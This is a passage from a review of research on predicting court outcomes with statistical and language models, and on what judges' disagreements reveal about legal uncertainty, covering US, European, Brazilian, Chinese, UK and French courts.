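Lera and colleagues also asked whether outcomes become easier to predict as a lawsuit goes on. Average entropy rose from about 0.77 for the earliest documents to 0.88 for the latest, because easy cases end early and leave mostly hard ones. Among cases of the same final length, entropy stayed between about 0.82 and 0.84 throughout. Cases that would last a long time were already hard to predict at the first filing, and later filings didn't make them easier to predict on average.

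This would surprise lawyers, since motions and exchanges of evidence are supposed to reveal how strong each side is. The study's design may explain some of it. The researchers excluded rulings that decide the whole case, because these record the outcome. They also excluded exhibits, on the ground that they rarely bear on the merits, although parties often put their evidence there. Because each embedding combines all the documents filed so far, one important document late in a long case may barely change it.

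### Indeterminate law or facts that nobody filed

The hardest cases may be difficult to predict because the law doesn't settle them. If a judge could reasonably decide either way, a fuller account of the facts wouldn't make the result much easier to predict. Alternatively, the decisive facts may be missing from the public record. The parties may know things they haven't filed, the evidence may be stronger or weaker than the filings suggest, and the outcome may depend on what happens at trial.

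Lera and colleagues say their data can't distinguish these explanations. Either would produce a forecast spread over several outcomes and a single recorded result. They suggest linking forecasts to the legal questions in each case, which might show whether uncertainty is concentrated where the law is unclear.

Settlement adds uncertainty that may have little to do with the law. Someone could be sure that a plaintiff would win at trial and still not know whether the defendant will make an acceptable offer first. The labels add to the problem because many private settlements appear in court records only as voluntary dismissals, which the study counts as losses for the plaintiff. A model that correctly predicts a settlement will therefore sometimes be marked wrong. The study records settlements in 34% of its cases, while an earlier estimate for two federal districts was about two-thirds.

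More than half of the documents with low to intermediate entropy came from cases that settled, compared with about a quarter of those with the lowest entropy and a third of those with the highest. Under Priest and Klein's theory, the clearest cases should settle most. Lera and colleagues suggest that many clear cases are never seriously contested, so there is nothing to negotiate. They add that the measure itself produces some of the pattern, because the model's most confident forecasts are mostly of wins and losses.

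They describe the predictability they found as a lower bound, because more information could only improve the forecasts. This is true of the highest achievable accuracy, which new inputs can never lower. A better model using the same filings might also exceed 61%.

They also treat the share of near-certain cases as a lower bound on the share that are legally easy, which is more doubtful. If a company sues someone over a debt and the person never responds, the company will almost certainly win by default, even if the debtor had a good legal defence. The outcome is predictable because one side didn't take part, so it is weak evidence of how clear the law was.

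### Strasbourg before the government replies

The usual early document for the European Court of Human Rights is the communicated case, which gives only the applicant's side. *JURI SAYS* (Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes a website that forecasts the court's decisions from these documents. Each month it trains a new model on the older cases and predicts the newest ones. Its database had 4,929 communicated cases, and its predictions were right 75% of the time over two years.

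Scores were lower in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications of the European Court of Human Rights* (Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues, 2021), where a model's F1 fell from 0.92 on the final facts to 0.64 on communicated cases. The baselines below come from the study's counts of test cases.

| Test year | Best accuracy from communicated cases | Always "violation" |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 68% | 60% |
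| 2019 | 67% | 58% |
| 2020 | 65% | 67% |

In 2020 the best model did worse than always predicting a violation. The researchers had trained the models on equal numbers of violations and non-violations, so the models couldn't learn that violations were more common. The documents still seem to have been of some use, since the best model's macro F1 was 0.61, while always predicting a violation would have scored about 0.40.

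It isn't clear why the website did better. Medvedeva and McBride mention that the later study had less data, and retraining every month probably helped too. The *JURI SAYS* article also gives no majority baseline, so the 75% might partly reflect a higher share of violations.

In another early-document study, described by Medvedeva and colleagues, Branting and colleagues tried to predict whether an American bar association would investigate a complaint about a lawyer. The best F1 from the text of the complaint was 0.52. Adding other details, such as the lawyer's history, raised it to 0.55. Adding the codes that staff assigned when they processed the complaint raised it to 0.70. The staff had read the complaints, so they may have noticed things in the text that the models missed. But choosing a code may also have been the first step in deciding whether to investigate, in which case the codes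 partly revealed the outcome.

### Complaints and briefs

*ClassActionPrediction* (Semo, Bernsohn and colleagues, 2022) used about 10,800 complaints from American class actions, in which one person sues on behalf of everyone with the same grievance. The models' only input was the plaintiffs' allegations and account of the facts. The best model was right 66.8% of the time, in a dataset where plaintiffs lost 50.8% of the cases.

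The researchers also gave 200 of the complaints to final-year law students and legal experts from their own company. They were right 53% of the time, which is not clearly better than guessing. A language model trained on the other complaints was right in 63% of the same cases, though it read only the beginning of longer complaints. When the people said they were confident, they were right 60% of the time, and the model was right in 67% of those cases. The people were badly calibrated, with an average gap of 17.5 points between their confidence and their accuracy. The model's gap was about 5 points, and a standard correction reduced it to about 2.

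Courts decided few of these cases, so the results don't show that lawyers can't predict what courts will do. A "win" nearly always means a settlement and a "loss" usually means an unopposed dismissal, and these two outcomes make up 91% of the dataset. Some of the dismissals may follow private settlements, as in the data of Lera and colleagues, so the dataset could count a successful claim as a loss.

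The model had also learned from thousands of outcomes which kinds of complaint tend to settle. In one example, it gave the most weight to "flsa", the abbreviation of a federal law on wages and overtime. Semo and colleagues found that some areas of law were strongly associated with one outcome. A lawyer who reads each complaint on its merits might know much more about the law but not how often each kind of complaint settles.

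Medvedeva and McBride summarise other studies that used similar documents. McConnell and colleagues predicted rulings on motions from the complaint with 61% accuracy. Tippett and colleagues used the lawyers' briefs and reported a Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.48, on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than chance. These studies covered different decisions and used different measures, so they don't show whether briefs are more informative than complaints, though we might expect them to be because they come later and contain the legal arguments.

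### Predicting an appeal from the ruling below

A lower court's decision is a more balanced document because a judge writes it after hearing both sides. It is also available before the losing party decides whether to appeal. de Menezes-Neto and Clementino (2022), in *Using deep learning to predict outcomes of legal appeals*, collected 765,602 appeals from small claims courts in north-eastern Brazil, most of which concern social security and other benefits. Three-judge panels hear these appeals and uphold the original decision 79% of the time. The models read only the text of the original decision. The researchers split the cases by date, with the training data ending in March 2018.

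The best model had an MCC of 0.37 on about 76,000 later appeals. The researchers also asked five federal judges and 17 court clerks, who had about 11 years' experience on average, to predict 690 of the appeals from the same text. The experts' MCC was 0.13. The five models scored between 0.19 and 0.35 on these 690 appeals, all higher than the experts, though the weakest model's lead could be due to chance.

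The accuracy implied by an MCC of 0.37 depends on how often the model predicts reversal. Accuracy would be about 80% if it predicted reversal in 15% of appeals, and about 75% if it did so in 30%. The latter is worse than always predicting that the panel will uphold the decision. The model clearly distinguishes some weak decisions from strong ones, but most of the uncertainty about reversals remains.

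Neither the models nor the experts saw the arguments in the appeal. Judges normally read a lawyer's explanation of why a ruling was wrong before deciding whether it was, so the experts lacked much of the material they know how to use. Their low score therefore doesn't measure how predictable these appeals are with the full file. Human performance is also a poor guide to the highest achievable accuracy, because the models used information in the same text that experienced judges and clerks had missed.

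German tax appeals also proved difficult. According to Medvedeva and McBride, Waltl and colleagues predicted them from lower-court rulings with an F1 of 0.57.

### Starting from evidence

Most benchmarks start with the facts the court found, but a litigant has only evidence. *Legal Fact Prediction* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024) proposes predicting the court's findings first. The system takes the plaintiff's claims and a list of both sides' evidence, and writes out the facts the judge is likely to accept. It then uses those facts to predict whether the judge will fully support, partly support or reject each claim.

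In one of their cases, a landlord claimed about 142,000 yuan from a tenant who ran a restaurant, for unpaid rent and other charges. The landlord submitted evidence that the tenant hadn't moved out by 7 July 2023. The tenant produced a closure notice and chat messages to show that the restaurant had closed on 31 May. The judge had to settle the date before working out what the tenant owed. The judge found that the tenant was still there in early July and awarded about 36,000 yuan. Someone who starts with the facts as the court found them doesn't have to resolve the dispute over the date.

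The researchers tested this method on 657 Chinese civil cases with 1,630 claims. Always predicting full support would have been right for 39% of the claims.

| Input | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Claims and evidence | 50.7% | 50.8% |
| Claims, evidence and predicted facts | 51.5% | 52.6% |
| Claims and the court's facts | 55.8% | 56.4% |

For four general-purpose models, predicting the facts first closed 38.5% of the average gap between using evidence and using the court's facts, a gain of only 1.4 percentage points. The predicted facts can't raise the maximum possible accuracy, because the model derives them entirely from the evidence it already has. Any gain must come from helping the model use that evidence better, as writing out intermediate steps often does.

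Giving the models the court's findings raised accuracy by only about five points, and they still got more than 40% of the claims wrong. So uncertainty about the facts was not the main problem for these models. They may have applied the law badly, or the findings may not have settled the amount of an award, which would make it hard to tell "fully" supported claims from "partly" supported ones.

The court's findings helped GPT-4o most when the defendant had filed no evidence, raising its accuracy from 50% to 62%. When both sides had filed evidence, accuracy rose only from 51% to 52%, which is surprising because conflicting evidence makes the facts harder to predict. The models seemed to give too much weight to unopposed evidence. With predicted facts and no evidence from the defendant, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly predicted the outcome of 94% of the claims in cases that the plaintiff won completely,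 but only 19% in cases that the plaintiff lost.

This benchmark is closer to real forecasting than one based on facts found by a court, but it isn't free of leakage. Liu and colleagues took the lists of evidence from published judgments, so the courts' descriptions may hint at which evidence the judges believed.

### Employment tribunals in the UK

Documents from before the decision are also hard to get for newer benchmarks. In the UK's employment tribunals, which hear claims such as unfair dismissal and discrimination, each side starts by filling in a standard form. Those forms would be ideal for forecasting, but researchers can rarely get them. *The CLC-UKET Dataset* instead uses GPT-4 to extract facts and claims from the judgments. It started with 52,339 decisions and dropped the one-page decisions, many of which recorded that the claimant had withdrawn or the employer had never responded.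 A forecast for someone deciding whether to file a claim would have to include those outcomes.

Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, measured how much leakage remains after this kind of extraction. They divided 13,253 tribunal judgments into 33,158 claims. Each input was a short description of the claim and a summary of the facts, usually about 80 words long, written by a language model told to leave out the outcome. Human reviewers still found language revealing the outcome in 26% of the test claims.

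The researchers then looked for leakage in the 5,000 three-word phrases that one of their models used. A language model marked 200 phrases, such as "respondents failed to", as revealing. A classifier trained on those 200 phrases alone predicted outcomes better than law PhD students specialising in employment law, who had read the summaries given to the other models.

When Watson and colleagues removed the 200 phrases and retrained the model on the remaining text, its score hardly fell. They conclude that judgments can still be useful for prediction if researchers check them for leakage. But the list of phrases was unreliable. In a sample of 30, a law professor agreed with the language model's labels only 53% of the time, and a PhD candidate 67%. Some revealing phrases probably remained, and removing phrases doesn't change which facts the judge chose to mention. The high score therefore doesn't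 show how well the model would have done with the parties' forms.

### Whether a stronger model would change the result

Lera and colleagues also tested a random forest, which was right for 62.7% of documents, and a simpler linear model, which was right for 58.3%, compared with 61.1% for the boosted trees. When they trained the boosted trees on lawsuits from some states and tested them on lawsuits from others, accuracy fell to 54.4%, so the model had probably learned some local law or practice.

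All these models used the same features, so their similar scores don't show that the filings contain no other predictive information. The study compressed the embedding of a lawsuit's full text into eight numbers and the embedding of the summaries into another eight. Two lawsuits could have almost the same numbers even if one plaintiff sued a week before the legal deadline and the other a week after it. The similar-case features recover some of the lost detail, but a classifier can't use a fact missing from its inputs. A language model that read the filings directly might detect whether the plaintiff met the deadline.

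Evidence from other courts is mixed on whether better text models improve forecasts. On Strasbourg's communicated cases, BERT models did no better than a support vector machine, but they had at most about 2,300 training cases and could read only part of a long document. In Brazil, with more than 600,000 training cases, the choice of model mattered a good deal. The MCC ranged from 0.26 to 0.37 on the full test set, and the best model used an older type of neural network than the others. For the UK tribunals, *The CLC-UKET Dataset* reports that small models trained on past outcomes beat GPT-4, which was given at most a few examples. Learning how a particular tribunal usually decides may be more useful than general skill at reading.

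Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, tested a much stronger model, GPT-5.4, on recent Strasbourg cases about freedom of expression. They gave it more than a forecaster would have: the facts from the judgment, the relevant national law and a list of the precedents that the court had cited. The model was right in 18 of 22 cases (82%) with a simple prompt, and in 17 (77%) with either of two prompts that set out how the court reasons in such cases. Always predicting a violation would also have been right in 17. Law students rated the model's reasoning as more complete when it followed an expert's step-by-step instructions, but its predictions didn't improve.

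Twenty-two cases are too few to show that a strong model can't beat the baseline. But the result suggests that better legal analysis won't automatically produce better predictions, at least when one outcome is so common.

For American lawsuits, a model that reads the whole record would probably do somewhat better than 61%, because the current features discard so much of it. It is less clear whether such a model would help with the cases that Lera and colleagues found hardest, since it would still lack private information and settlement negotiations. A fair test would need new lawsuits, because the existing ones were all filed by 2022 and a current language model may have read about their outcomes.

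## What judges' votes and random assignment reveal

Lera and colleagues couldn't tell whether their hardest lawsuits depended on unclear law or on missing facts, partly because each lawsuit had only one recorded result. When a panel publishes its votes, however, we can see whether judges who heard the same case agreed. And if a court assigns cases to single judges at random, the judges get similar sets of cases, so we can compare how often each of them reaches a given result.

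### Split votes in Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights ends its judgments with the vote on each question, in phrases such as "by nine votes to eight". Xu and colleagues wrote text-matching rules to collect these votes for the ten most prominent articles of the Convention. In about 7% of their 17,604 case-article pairs, at least one judge voted against the majority. In seven-judge chambers, about 60% of these split votes were six to one.

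Open disagreement is therefore rare in this court. Even if every split had been four to three, two judges picked at random from the same panel would have disagreed on only about 4% of the pairs. Most splits were more lopsided, so the true figure must be lower.

Some of the lone dissenters may have been the judge elected for the country the applicant was suing, who normally sits in chamber cases against that country. According to research Xu and colleagues cite, these judges dissent more often than their colleagues when the court finds a violation.

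### Why the judges disagree

Xu and colleagues group the possible causes of a split vote by whether they lie in the case or in the judges. In the case, the law may support more than one interpretation, the file may be long and confusing, or there may be a social or political controversy with no settled rule. The judges come from 46 countries with different legal traditions and may also hold different values. A judge's views can change over time, and so can the case law. Careless mistakes are possible too, but the researchers expect few in this court. They leave out uncertainty about the facts, reasoning that the court doesn't weigh evidence itself, although it sometimes has to settle what happened.

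To test some of these causes, they chose case features as proxies and compared the average entropy of the votes in cases with and without each feature. Entropy, calculated as it was for forecasts, is zero for a unanimous vote, 0.41 for six to one, 0.60 for five to two and 0.68 for four to three.

| Feature of the case | Cause it stands for | Average entropy without it | Average entropy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
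| The court later listed it as a "key case" | unclear law | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| The state has a strong democratic reputation | social and political context | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| The applicant is vulnerable | social and political context | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| The Grand Chamber decided it | differences in judges' values | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The researchers expected more disagreement among judges in key cases, which often raise new and complex legal questions, but they found slightly less. Legal experts suggested that the court chooses its key cases after deciding them and may prefer those on which the judges agreed, since a controversial ruling makes a poor guide for later cases. If so, the result reflects how the court selects key cases and provides little evidence about whether unclear law divides judges.

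Xu and colleagues conclude that social and political context is the main source of disagreement, but their evidence is thin. If the averages included the 93% of pairs with unanimous votes, they would be close to zero, so the comparison must cover only split votes. It therefore shows how deeply panels divided when they did divide, but not how often they divided. The Grand Chamber could split far more often than the chambers do, and the table would still show no difference.

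The gap for states with a strong reputation is also small, at 0.03, whereas a second dissenter in a chamber adds 0.19. The gap for vulnerable applicants is larger, but the paper's test statistic implies that chance would produce a gap this large about 6% of the time, not 0.6% as the paper reports.

### Errors on unanimous cases

Xu and colleagues next trained a version of BERT, already pretrained on legal text, to do outcome classification. Given the facts section of each judgment and a list of the articles the applicant had invoked, the model predicted which of those articles the court had found violated. In the F1 scores below, an article counts as a non-violation only if the applicant had invoked it, which makes the task harder than telling relevant articles from irrelevant ones.

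| Test pairs | Number | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 1,463 | 69.3 |
| Split | 112 | 53.7 |
| All | 1,575 | 68.0 |

The model did much worse when the judges disagreed. But split votes were so rare that removing them all raises the overall score only from 68.0 to 69.3, and from 68.3 to 71.1 on a separate validation set. Most of the shortfall comes from questions on which the judges agreed, so visible dissent explains little of it. Stiglitz's Supreme Court model also made some of its errors on unanimous cases.

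The researchers also measured how much the facts helped by comparing the probability the model assigned to the correct answer with the probability assigned by a second model that saw no text. Reading the facts typically multiplied this probability by about 1.7 for unanimous pairs and by about 0.9 for split pairs, so the facts of split pairs were slightly misleading on average.

Among the split pairs, the researchers found almost no relation between how evenly the judges divided and how difficult the question was for the model (a correlation of −0.07). If the model's difficulty had reflected how close the case was, a four to three vote should have been harder for it than a six to one vote. Split cases may instead be unusual in other ways that make them hard to classify.

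Published votes are an imperfect measure of how uncertain the judges were. They can hide disagreement, because judges discuss a case before voting, and one with mild doubts may join the majority to keep the court united. A committee of three can give judgment only if it is unanimous, so its cases never appear as split. A lone dissent, on the other hand, can suggest more uncertainty than there was, because another panel drawn from the same court would probably have reached the same result.

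The scores are also uncertain because there are few split votes to test on. The test set has only 112 split pairs and the validation set 135, and the model's F1 on split votes was 53.7 in one set and 42.2 in the other. The model dates from 2020 and is small by current standards. A stronger one would probably classify the unanimous cases better, which would confirm that much of the error on them was reducible.

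### Matching the judges' votes

The model was badly overconfident, with a calibration error of about 24 percentage points. Xu and colleagues tried to correct this with temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. Their constant was about 5.5, which turns a probability of 99% into 70%. Scaling doesn't change which answer gets the higher probability, so the F1 stays the same.

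They also trained the model on soft labels, which record the share of judges on each side. After a six-to-one vote for a violation, the target is 86% instead of 100%.

To test whether either method brought the model closer to the judges, the researchers measured the gap between the model's probability of a violation and the share of judges who found one. If six of seven judges found a violation and the model gave it a 60% chance, the gap is about 26 percentage points.

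| Version of the model | F1, all pairs | Calibration error, all pairs | Distance from votes, unanimous pairs | Distance from votes, split pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.0 | 23.8 | 25.1 | 41.0 |
| Temperature scaling | 68.0 | 3.0 | 37.2 | 28.3 |
| Soft labels | 65.2 | 22.3 | 24.7 | 40.7 |

Temperature scaling nearly eliminated the calibration error. It also pushed nearly all the probabilities towards the middle, which brought them closer to the votes on split pairs but further from the votes on unanimous pairs. The researchers don't count the improvement on split pairs as a better match with the judges.

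Calibrating a model's forecasts is a different goal from matching them closely to the judges' votes. Suppose a model can predict that a seven-judge court will be unanimous but has only a 70% chance of picking the winning side. Its forecast for that side should be 70%, even though the vote will be seven to nothing. The vote share measures how divided the judges were at the end, but a forecast must also account for uncertainty about which side they will take. A model can match the votes and stay calibrated only if it can predict the outcome well.

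Soft labels barely changed the distance from the votes, and the F1 on split pairs fell from 53.7 to 46.2. One reason may be that the votes were unanimous for 93% of the targets, so those targets didn't change. The method did better on the validation set, where the F1 on split pairs rose by about two points and the distance fell from 41 to 35. With so few split votes, we can't tell which result is more typical.

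### Asylum claims in New York

U.S. immigration judges decide asylum claims on their own, and courts assign most claims to their judges at random. Fischman applied his bounds on inconsistency, indeterminacy and error to the New York immigration court, the busiest in the country.

To make the judges' caseloads comparable, Fischman used only claims by Chinese applicants that the court decided in 2003. He dropped claims raised as a defence against deportation, because many of those applicants were detained and the court may not have assigned their cases randomly. This left 2,593 claims. He counted withdrawn and abandoned claims as refusals, because applicants were more likely to give up if they had been assigned a strict judge. Excluding those claims would have hidden part of the difference between judges.

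Among the 27 judges who decided at least 50 of the claims, one granted 2% and another 89%. The rest were spread fairly evenly in between, so the disparity wasn't due to a few outliers.

Given these grant rates, two randomly chosen judges would disagree about at least 28.8% of the claims, and perhaps as many as 51.7%. If every claim had one right answer, the judges decided at least 20% of them wrongly. If 20% of the claims were indeterminate, the judges were still wrong in at least 10%. If no judge made a mistake, at least 84% of the claims must have been indeterminate. The immigration scholar Stephen Legomsky has argued that many asylum cases have no single right answer, but at 84%, all the judges would have agreed on at most 16% of the docket.

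In asylum cases, error and indeterminacy can involve facts as well as law. Applicants must show a "well-founded fear of persecution", and judges may interpret that phrase differently or disagree about whether an applicant is telling the truth. Grant rates don't show how much of the disparity between judges comes from each.

By the judge-blind bound explained earlier, the 20% minimum error rate also means that no predictor that ignored the judge's identity could have been right about more than roughly 80% of these claims, even if it had read every document and heard every witness. The actual maximum may be much lower. If judges disagreed as often as the upper bound allows, every claim would have won before about half of the judges, and the best judge-blind prediction would have been barely better than a coin toss.

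A predictor given only the judge's name could have done fairly well. If the grant rates were spread evenly from 2% to 89%, always predicting each judge's more common result would be right about 72% of the time.

The disagreement here is at least seven times as large as the visible disagreement in Strasbourg. Part of the difference comes from how the two courts work. Strasbourg judges deliberate together and publish votes only at the end, while a New York immigration judge hears the applicant and decides alone. We don't know how often Strasbourg judges would disagree if each decided alone.

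### Easy and hard appeals

Appeals are useful for comparing judges because several hear each case. Many judges say that only about 10% of cases are hard enough to require them to make new law, while models of settlement such as Priest and Klein's suggest that most are hard. Fischman (2020) tested these views in *How Many Cases Are Easy?*, assuming only that reasonable judges shouldn't disagree about an easy case. When judges disagree, either the case was hard or at least one of them made a clear error. As with indeterminacy and error, the data can only rule out some combinations of the share of hard cases and the rate of clear errors.

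In asylum appeals in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, judges disagreed so widely that many cases must have been hard, many decisions must have been clear errors, or both. Votes in labour and environmental cases in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, fitted the judges' own view much better, as they were consistent with 90% of cases being easy and 1% of decisions being clear errors.

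If those figures are right, a predictor that gave the legally correct answer in every easy case and guessed in the hard ones would match 94% of the decisions, far above the 80% limit for the New York asylum claims. But the D.C. Circuit data are also consistent with a larger share of hard cases, because judges can agree about a case that the law doesn't settle. Appeals judges also influence each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence that a case was easy than agreement between judges working alone.

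### Models of individual judges

Fischman's bounds use only how often each judge reaches a given result. Researchers can also train a separate model for each judge to study which cases the judges treat differently.

Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, did this for 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. After a bail hearing, a magistrate can release a defendant on a personal bond or require a cash payment first. The magistrates granted personal bonds in 17.5% of the 22,361 cases studied.

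For each magistrate, the researchers generated every small decision tree that predicted their decisions about as well as the best such tree. About 18% of the decisions contradicted all the magistrate's trees. The researchers read the paperwork for 100 of these and found an explanation for every one. Some were clerical errors, such as a form with boxes ticked for two incompatible kinds of bond. In others, the magistrate knew about charges or detention in another county, or had heard details of the alleged crime that the database didn't record. For instance, two defendants might both be charged with family assault even though one had hurt the victim far more seriously.

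This is useful evidence that missing information and wrong labels cause errors that might otherwise look like arbitrary judging. But it is weaker than 100 out of 100 suggests, because the magistrates write down reasons for their decisions, so someone who looks for a distinguishing detail will usually find one. A better test would also check whether similar details appeared in cases that the trees predicted correctly, without changing the result.

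Manchanda and colleagues then removed the unexplained decisions, which earlier trees had got wrong, and trained one tree for each magistrate. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, the tree matched at least 85% of the remaining decisions. These figures overstate how predictable the magistrates are because of that removal. Before it, the best tree's accuracy ranged from about 60% to 99% across magistrates, while always predicting a refusal would have been right in 82.5% of cases overall.

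The researchers also matched similar cases and found that the same magistrate reached the same result 76% of the time, compared with about 55% for two different magistrates. The matched cases were probably not typical of the docket, since two magistrates who each refused 82.5% of defendants at random would agree 71% of the time, not 55%. But the gap between 76% and 55% is still evidence that the magistrates differed systematically. The trees for one pair of magistrates gave opposite predictions for 94% of defendants aged 24 or younger.

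French custody rulings show a similar but smaller effect. In *The Judge Variable*, Zambrano (2025) studied 18,937 appeal rulings about where children should live after their parents separate. The French Civil Code lists factors that judges may consider but doesn't say how to weigh them. Zambrano trained a separate model for each of 13 judges, and a general model on the pooled rulings of judges with fewer than 300 decisions. He then compared the models on the same test cases.

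With random forests, the judge's own model outperformed the general model for all 13 judges, by an average of about five points of macro F1. With boosted trees, it did so for nine of the 13, and the average gain was about three points. The individual models were trained on a small fraction of the data used for the general model.

Zambrano concludes that each judge has a distinctive way of deciding. That may be true, but the comparison has weaknesses. Each judge's test set contained only 62 to 165 rulings. A model trained on one judge may also have learned the habits of that judge's court or period. And because each child counts as a separate ruling, siblings from one case could appear in both the training and test data unless the split kept them together. That overlap would help the judge's own model but not the general one.

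In ordinary American civil cases, knowing the judge seems to help less in predicting the outcome than in asylum cases. Mahari and Lera (2024), in *Early Career Citations Capture Judicial Idiosyncrasies and Predict Judgments*, collected 112,312 decisions by federal trial judges. To test whether courts assigned cases at random, they checked whether any judge had received unusually many or few cases of a particular type. They found a deviation in only 0.7% of 18,355 such tests.

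They then tried to predict whether the plaintiff would win without using any facts of the case. The inputs included the judge's gender, party, experience, workload and past rate of ruling for plaintiffs, as well as the region and date. On test sets with equal numbers of wins and losses, where guessing would be right half the time, the models were right 56 to 65% of the time, depending on the type of case. Some of the gain over guessing came from the region and date rather than from the judges.

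A judge's choice of precedents early in their career worked about as well. Mahari and Lera counted how often each judge cited well-known cases in the first 10% of their decisions, and compressed these counts into 30 numbers. Models that used these numbers did significantly better than chance for 6 to 8% of the 224 judges with enough test cases. They infer that a small group of judges routinely relies on factors outside the law. The other judges may differ from one another too, but the test could miss this, because for a judge with only 40 test cases the model has to be right about 65% of the time to do significantly better than chance.

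### What the judge's name adds

*Bias, Consistency, and Partisanship in U.S. Asylum Cases* (Raman, Vera and Manna, 2022) reviews earlier studies that predicted immigration judges' asylum decisions with 80 to 87% accuracy, using inputs such as the judge's past decisions and the applicant's nationality. Other models predicted outcomes before the trial, to help lawyers decide where to spend their time, and were 71 to 81% accurate. The paper doesn't give majority baselines for these scores. The scores cover different claims from Fischman's, so his 80% limit doesn't apply to them.

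A high score of this kind can reflect disagreement among judges rather than clear asylum law. For the New York claims, knowing the judge's name could raise the accuracy ceiling from about 80% at most to as much as 100%. The gain would come entirely from claims that some judges would grant and others would refuse. In general, a model can gain more accuracy from the name when a court's treatment of similar applicants depends more on the judge.

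Fischman connects legal certainty with consistency between judges. If every judge would decide a dispute the same way, people can work out in advance how the law will apply to them and plan accordingly. A New York applicant assigned to the judge with the 2% grant rate could be almost certain of losing, but someone still deciding whether to apply couldn't know which judge they would get. The assigned applicant's near-certainty of losing also doesn't show that the claim was weak, since another judge might have granted it.

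Raman and colleagues try to measure how much outcomes depend on things other than the merits. Using nearly six million immigration proceedings, they compare decisions about applicants of the same nationality, in the same court and the same five-year period. One score measures how often a judge agrees with other judges, and another measures how often similar cases came out differently under a different political climate. They report that these scores explain 58.5% of the variation in decisions, and conclude that politics and which judge hears the case matter more than the merits.

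The data don't support that comparison, because they contain no information about the merits of the cases. Two applicants from the same country may have very different stories, but the study treats them as similar. The political score for a decision also depends on how the judge decided it, so some relation between the score and the outcome is built in.

Zambrano describes a 2020 study that predicted Strasbourg outcomes with 65% accuracy from the judges' surnames alone. That accuracy may partly reflect which country was being sued, not just who the judges were. The judge from that country normally sits in the case, so the surnames help to identify the country, which is itself a useful predictor.

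Where a court doesn't assign cases at random, this problem is harder to avoid. In *When Fairness Isn't Statistical*, Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta (2025) applied machine learning to more than 59,000 Canadian refugee decisions and argue that a statistical disparity isn't enough to establish unfairness. According to Zambrano's account of the study, the judge's identity was one of the strongest predictors, and the model's F1 rose from 89.8 to 93.8 when the researchers kept only six judges with extremely high or low grant rates. We would expect an increase, because such a judge's name is almost enough to predict the result. The study also found that vulnerable applicants, including minors, went disproportionately to the judges who granted the fewest claims. In that court, the judge's name is related to both the judge's habits and the kind of applicant, so the accuracy it adds can't be attributed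 to unequal treatment alone.

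## Giving the same case to many deciders

Judges on a panel hear the same case but discuss it before they vote, and judges who sit alone decide different cases. Researchers can avoid both problems by giving one case file to many people and asking each to decide it alone. Everyone has the same information, so any disagreement must come from the deciders. The share who choose each result is a direct estimate of p, the chance that a randomly chosen judge would reach that result.

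### Judges with identical files

Partridge and Eldridge used this design in a 1974 study of sentencing in the Second Circuit, which covers the federal courts of New York, Connecticut and Vermont. Fifty trial judges read the same 20 files from real cases and chose a sentence for each. In 16 of the cases, they disagreed about whether the defendant should go to prison. In one extortion case, the sentences ranged from three years with no fine to 20 years with a fine of $65,000.

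Federal law then set little more than a maximum sentence for most crimes, so judges could lawfully disagree this much. Congress later introduced detailed guidelines, but *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2017) reports that sentences still vary a good deal between judges.

Later experiments changed details of the case file to find out what judges respond to. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal against a war crimes conviction, based on a real case from the former Yugoslavia. The defendant had supported an army that committed atrocities. The legal question was whether a court could convict him without proof that he had directed his help specifically at the crimes.

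Some judges received a precedent that supported the conviction, and others received one that supported reversing it. The defendant also varied. One version regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, while the other showed no remorse and ridiculed the tribunal. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the affirmance rates for the two defendants differed by 45%. Law professors had expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant's character.

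*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) reports that when the precedent supported the conviction, all the judges upheld it for the remorseless defendant, but only 40% did so for the remorseful one. Two judges given the remorseful defendant's file would therefore have disagreed about half the time. These figures are rough because the study had only 31 judges for four versions of the file.

The defendant's character is legally irrelevant, but its effect on decisions is predictable. A predictor that doesn't know the judge's identity could learn this effect from details in the case file. It might not learn it from published opinions, because none of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. Three judges reversed the conviction after giving reasons for upholding it. If these were slips, about 10% of the recorded outcomes were wrong, though judges would presumably make fewer slips if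 they had more than an hour.

### A car accident in two states

*Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022) used a more ordinary case. A passenger sued the friend who was driving after a car accident caused her $750,000 in pain and other non-economic harm. Nebraska law would let her recover all of it, but Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000. Sixty-one federal judges had 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied.

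Half the versions placed the judge in Wyoming, where a fixed rule requires the law of the state where the accident happened. The others placed the judge in South Dakota, whose looser standard calls for the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Posner and Saran (2026) took this to mean the state where both friends lived, which was never the state where the accident happened. They also varied which friend was more sympathetic. The percentages below come from the comparison in their paper, *Silicon Formalism*.

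| Court | Place of accident | More sympathetic party | Law that should apply | Judges who applied it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Dakota | Kansas | plaintiff | Nebraska | 54% |
| South Dakota | Kansas | defendant | Nebraska | 75% |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | plaintiff | Kansas | 18% |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | defendant | Kansas | 33% |
| Wyoming | Kansas | plaintiff | Kansas | 33% |
| Wyoming | Kansas | defendant | Kansas | 100% |
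| Wyoming | Nebraska | plaintiff | Nebraska | 100% |
| Wyoming | Nebraska | defendant | Nebraska | 75% |

Overall, 52% of the judges applied the law that Klerman and Spamann considered correct. They found at best weak evidence that the law affected the decisions. Unlike the war crimes study, theirs found no effect of sympathy.

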